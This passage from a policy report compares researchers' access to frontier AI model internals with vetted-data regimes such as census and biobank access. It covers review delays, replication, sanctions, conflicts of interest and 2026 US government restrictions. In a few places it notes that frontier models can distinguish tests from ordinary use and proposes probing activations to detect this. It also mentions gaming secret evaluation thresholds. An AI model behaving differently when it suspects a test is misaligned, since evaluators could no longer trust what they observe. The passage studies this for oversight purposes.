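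Competition makes more sense for projects that fine-tune a large model many times or run millions of long tasks. For the psychologist's study, the scarcest resource is the time of engineers who understand the model and of staff who can check outputs. A programme could give every vetted researcher a small starting allowance and save the full competition for large requests and for help from these engineers and staff.

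An AI programme could also reserve some time for newcomers of any age, as the Department of Energy does for early-career researchers. The programme's judges would need to be independent of the developer, because they would see what the developer's critics planned to investigate.

### Deadlines and published statistics

US statistical agencies must decide on applications within fixed periods and publish their average review times. Harrington and Vermeulen found much looser practice among AI developers in 2024. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process applications for API credits, Anthropic reviewed them monthly, and Cohere gave no timescale. None of these programmes gave access to activations, and applications for that access would take longer to review.

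A deadline on the application alone would not be enough for the psychologist. Under limits used elsewhere, a decision could take 84 days, as at a single US statistical agency, and a dispute with the developer another 30, as in the first round of objections under the EU's rules. If she then worked for a month and waited six weeks for a review of her results, the project would take about six months. The programme should therefore publish times for every stage. It should also count withdrawn applications, which the US figures leave out, because a researcher may withdraw after months of questions without being refused.

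Deadlines are hard to enforce when no staff are available to meet them, as happened at several US agencies in 2025. A programme also cannot grant access automatically when a deadline passes, because the applicant might want to steal the model. It could instead require a developer that causes a delay to explain it publicly and extend the researcher's access by the same amount of time.

Developers can also withdraw a model while a researcher waits. Harrington and Vermeulen urge them to keep clearly labelled versions stable, and note that Google publishes the date when it will discontinue each version of Gemini. If the psychologist's project is approved, the developer should be required to keep the version she is studying available until her results have passed review, and for long enough afterwards for another team to repeat the work.

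## Where the comparison with AI models fails

The psychologist's study suggests that many safeguards from other fields would work for model internals after some changes. But a frontier model differs from a census file or a genome archive in six ways that could undermine the comparison. Some only require a custodian to redesign its procedures, while others remove a condition that the older access regimes depended on. The table lists the differences from least to most serious.

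| Difference | In other fields | With frontier models | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Records stay useful for years | New versions appear every few months | Calls for redesign |
| The object of study | Mostly fixed records | A system that someone has to run and that its developer can change | Calls for redesign |
| Sanctions | Criminal penalties for census data, often contracts elsewhere | Mostly contracts | Calls for redesign |
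| What needs protection | Mainly the people and firms in the records | Weights, trade secrets and the public | Weakens it |
| Who holds the resource | Usually a body that is not the subject of the research | The company under study | Defeats it where access is voluntary |
| Who decides on access | Mostly bodies with published rules | Increasingly the US government, under unpublished rules | Defeats it for models the government restricts |

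### Time between model releases

US statistical agencies took an average of 53 days in 2025 to review an application for one agency's data. The data centers' 2024 procedures set a minimum of eight weeks for checking ordinary results, which brings the total to 109 days. The Census Bureau has since cut that minimum to six weeks, reducing the total to 95 days. Neither total includes the research itself or the security clearance, which can take another two or three months.

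Frontier models change faster than this. Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos is the same underlying model for approved organisations. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to the Royal United Services Institute's commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Version 5.1 came next, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days after the launch of Fable 5. A new version therefore appeared about every 77 days on average.

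A researcher who applied on 9 June and met only average delays would have had 44 days for research if she wanted cleared results before version 5.2 appeared. Applications to several statistical agencies took 129 days on average, which, with even the shorter output check, would have used up all 153 days between her application and the release.

Research before a model's release would be impossible at the pace of vetted data access in other fields. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks of access, and the EU code's usual minimum is only 20 business days.

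However, many research questions don't require the newest model. If the psychologist finds that a model recognises children but answers them as adults, the next version may well do the same, and she can check that more quickly because she already has her conversations and code. Some of the delay is avoidable. The Census Bureau takes about a week to clear results that give only direction and statistical significance, and a developer could offer a similarly fast route for simple counts.

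### Retired models and replication

A second team that wants to check a finding needs the same model, and the developer decides when to retire it. Suppose a developer withdraws a model a year after its release. The first team applies on release day, spends 109 days on reviews and 60 on research, and has its results on day 169. A second team that needs the same amount of time has to apply within the next 27 days to finish before the model is withdrawn. Few journals would have published the first team's paper within those 27 days.

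Charnock and colleagues consider it important for independent replication that researchers keep access to the same model after newer ones replace it. Continued access also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best test runs.

Keeping the weights is not enough. The second team also needs the developer's standing instructions to the model, the same filters and the same sampling settings. Even then, a model that chooses its words partly at random won't repeat its replies exactly, so the team should compare rates. If 30% of the psychologist's 20,000 replies were unsuitable for children, random variation alone would make two runs differ by more than about 0.9 percentage points in fewer than 5% of cases. The calculation is

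1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 20,000) ≈ 0.009.

A larger gap would suggest that something about the model or its settings had changed.

The Census Bureau handles a similar problem by keeping a project's files on its servers for two years after the project ends and then moving them to tape, from which staff can restore them if a journal asks for more analysis. A developer could archive its models in the same way. The weights of the psychologist's trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which is cheap to store. The processors that hold a running model are expensive, but she would need them for little more than half an hour to run all her conversations. A developer could load each retired model for a few days every quarter and let several teams share the session.

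### A model as an object of study

Everyone who correctly calculates an average from a census file gets the same result. An AI model, by contrast, produces output to study only when someone pays to run it, and its developer can change it without telling its users. Frontier models often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a study is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it.

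Datasets can change over time, as AI models do. Volunteers withdraw from UK Biobank, and Facebook had to correct a dataset that left out about half of its US users. Researchers can cope with such changes if the custodian labels each version and explains what changed. An AI developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of each version's weights. Confidential computing can provide a signed fingerprint of the model being run, which a researcher could compare with the published one to confirm that she was studying the version the developer had named. Running a model also costs money, but supercomputing centres already have ways to share such costs.

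Having to run the model also has an advantage, because it lets researchers experiment. A psychologist can change one word in a conversation with the model, run it again and compare the answers, as often as her usage allowance permits, whereas an economist who studies factory closures can't close a factory to see what happens to wages nearby.

A model's awareness of tests is partly a reason to give researchers more access. Researchers who see only a model's replies may be unable to tell whether it behaved well because it suspected a test. With access to its activations, they could look for a pattern that signals this suspicion, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. They would need to interpret the result carefully, since suppressing the pattern might also disturb other parts of the model. None of the data regimes offers a method for this problem, so AI researchers will have to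 develop their own.

### Sanctions

Someone who discloses confidential census data can go to prison, and even revealing that a firm is in the data counts as disclosure. Outsiders who study AI models mostly face weaker penalties, because the legal safeguards that Charnock and colleagues list are non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for the work. A developer could sue a doctoral student who leaked a model's weights, but the student could not pay for the damage.

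This difference matters less than it seems, because other regimes, including UK Biobank's and NIH's, rely on contracts too. Criminal law is also hard to enforce across borders, as UK Biobank found when an investigation led to China.

Criminal law also gives AI developers some protection. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States. In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But that instruction may not cover a researcher who misuses material she had permission to see.

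A legislature could fill this gap with a law modelled on the census rules, but the law would have to be much narrower. Census secrecy protects people who have no stake in whether a researcher's findings embarrass the Bureau. A lifelong duty to keep secret everything a researcher saw at an AI developer would also protect the developer from criticism. A better law would make it a crime to take model weights or deliberately bypass the enclave's controls, and would protect the right to publish findings.

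Penalties would do little to prevent honest mistakes. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's methods to another without meaning to. They suggest limiting access to what the task requires and using temporary accounts that close automatically. These measures are more useful than penalties because they limit what an evaluator learns.

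### Measuring the danger of a finding

Data access regimes mainly protect the people and firms that the records describe. An AI access regime has to protect the developer's weights and trade secrets, and members of the public who might be harmed if a study revealed how to misuse the model.

A custodian can use the size of an export to roughly gauge the risk that someone is stealing the weights. The risk to trade secrets is harder to measure, and the danger posed by a research finding is the hardest. A census checker can count the people behind an average, but a custodian has no comparable number for the danger of a method that gets a model to explain how to attack a water system.

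In principle, a checker could estimate the added harm from publishing such a method as

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H,

where N is the number of people who would attempt the attack, p₀ and p₁ are their chances of success without and with the published method, and H is the damage from one success. An experiment can estimate only part of this. Suppose 100 novices receive the method and another 100 do not, and 12 and 7 of them respectively complete a harmless substitute task. The difference is 5 percentage points, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 13 points. Nobody can measure N in a laboratory, and if it could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the estimate of harm varies a hundredfold.

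A dispute in June 2026 showed how little agreement there was on such questions. RUSI reports that a disagreement over one perceived jailbreak was among the reasons the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models. News emerged only afterwards that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework to assess how severe such flaws are.

Disclosure risk cannot always be measured either. UK Biobank's committee admitted that research on re-identifying its volunteers lacked rigour, yet the charity had shared their data for years. Software security researchers also work without an exact measure of danger. When they find a flaw, they usually report it privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish.

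Withholding a finding while the developer fixes the problem suits many findings about closed models, because a developer can often block a jailbreak within weeks, whereas nobody can change a leaked genome. The EU code normally limits withholding to 30 business days, which fits this approach. The approach works less well if the same method also succeeds on models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can repair every copy.

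An AI custodian can check most outputs by rules like those in other fields, but has to rely on expert judgement for dangerous findings. This weakens the comparison, but most studies raise no such problem. For example, an attacker would learn nothing useful from a psychologist's finding that a model talks to children as if they were adults. An independent panel should judge the difficult cases, since a developer could describe almost any criticism as dangerous.

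### A custodian that is also the subject

The Census Bureau can let economists study wages because the results rarely threaten it. An AI developer that lets outsiders study its model may lose customers or face a lawsuit because of what they find. The developer lacks most of what makes a statistical office an acceptable judge of research proposals.

Developers often invite outside assessments that no law requires. Charnock and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits to the company may outweigh the drawbacks. Good test results give developers credibility, and outsiders can find faults that a company would rather fix early. But these benefits don't give a developer a reason to allow a study it doesn't expect to gain from, such as one that might show its product harms children. A company that agrees to an assessment can also still limit its scope. Apollo Research, for example, complained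 that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment.

The comparison with a statistical office fails for a purely voluntary programme because the developer has a stake in what researchers find. Better staff or stricter security would not change that. Facebook's past partnerships with researchers are a better guide to what such a programme would produce.

The comparison holds where the law takes the decision about access away from the company. Platforms have the same conflict of interest as AI developers, and the EU's rules let platforms raise trade-secret objections only if they also propose another way to meet the request. The slow start of those rules is a practical failure that more staff and experience could fix.

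Even under a good law, researchers would still depend on the developer. The developer's engineers run the model and know how it works, so a researcher could receive a modified version without realising it. Fingerprints of the weights would reduce this risk, but they wouldn't reveal relevant documents or test results that the developer withheld. A regulator with the power to inspect the company could look for those.

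### Government control of the strongest models

An independent decision-maker will often be a government body, and in 2026 the US government, concerned mainly about cybersecurity, began to influence who could use the strongest models at all. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). From April, Anthropic gave an early version to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

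The executive order Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model, and to choose those partners with the government. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

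Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from other users. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only government-approved customers could use its new GPT-5.6 model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). A week later the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

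The extent of the government's control is in dispute. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was choosing which companies could use the latest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that lower-cost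 open models were due to be exempt. This exemption would spare much of the academic research that already uses such models.

The case for some government control is serious. A model that finds exploitable flaws could help attackers within days of its release, and a short delay gives the people who run hospitals and power grids time to repair their systems. Governments may also know about threats that a company doesn't. RUSI accepts that tiered access has advantages, such as letting vetted experts work with versions that lack the usual guardrails. Even a strongly critical paper, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

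Most of the objections concern secrecy and the lack of limits. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without authority from Congress. It says officials could, for example, secretly grant one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the supposedly voluntary programme as involuntary pre-approval. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 3 August five senators asked the administration what standards justify restricting a model, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane.

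RUSI says that allied countries have learned they can lose access to a frontier model overnight, which may push them towards building their own or adopting Chinese open models. RUSI contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in published law when the AI Office may demand access to a model.

For outside researchers, the purpose of the US system matters as much as its secrecy. Under the order, early access for trusted partners is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order's section on frontier models mentions researchers only as people who may receive the government's assessments of a model. Anthropic's programmes for Mythos serve organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research, so the psychologist's study would probably not qualify. As a European, she would also have lost access to Fable 5 in June, without warning and for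 19 days, even if she had been thoroughly vetted.

The comparison fails when the security rules for access to AI models are secret. Other fields have security rules too. NIH excludes institutions in six named countries, and the Department of Energy checks projects for export-controlled technology. But a geneticist can read NIH's list and its security standard before she applies. An AI researcher can't prepare an application under a framework she isn't allowed to read, or appeal against a threshold that nobody outside the government knows.

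A fair system could include some secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep their detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review a model. Keeping the tests secret is sensible because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. If the government adopted rules like these and added a route for independent research, its control would resemble NIH's country restrictions, which are burdensome but predictable. Under the present arrangement, an access programme for the strongest models can't guarantee that approved projects will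 be able to continue.
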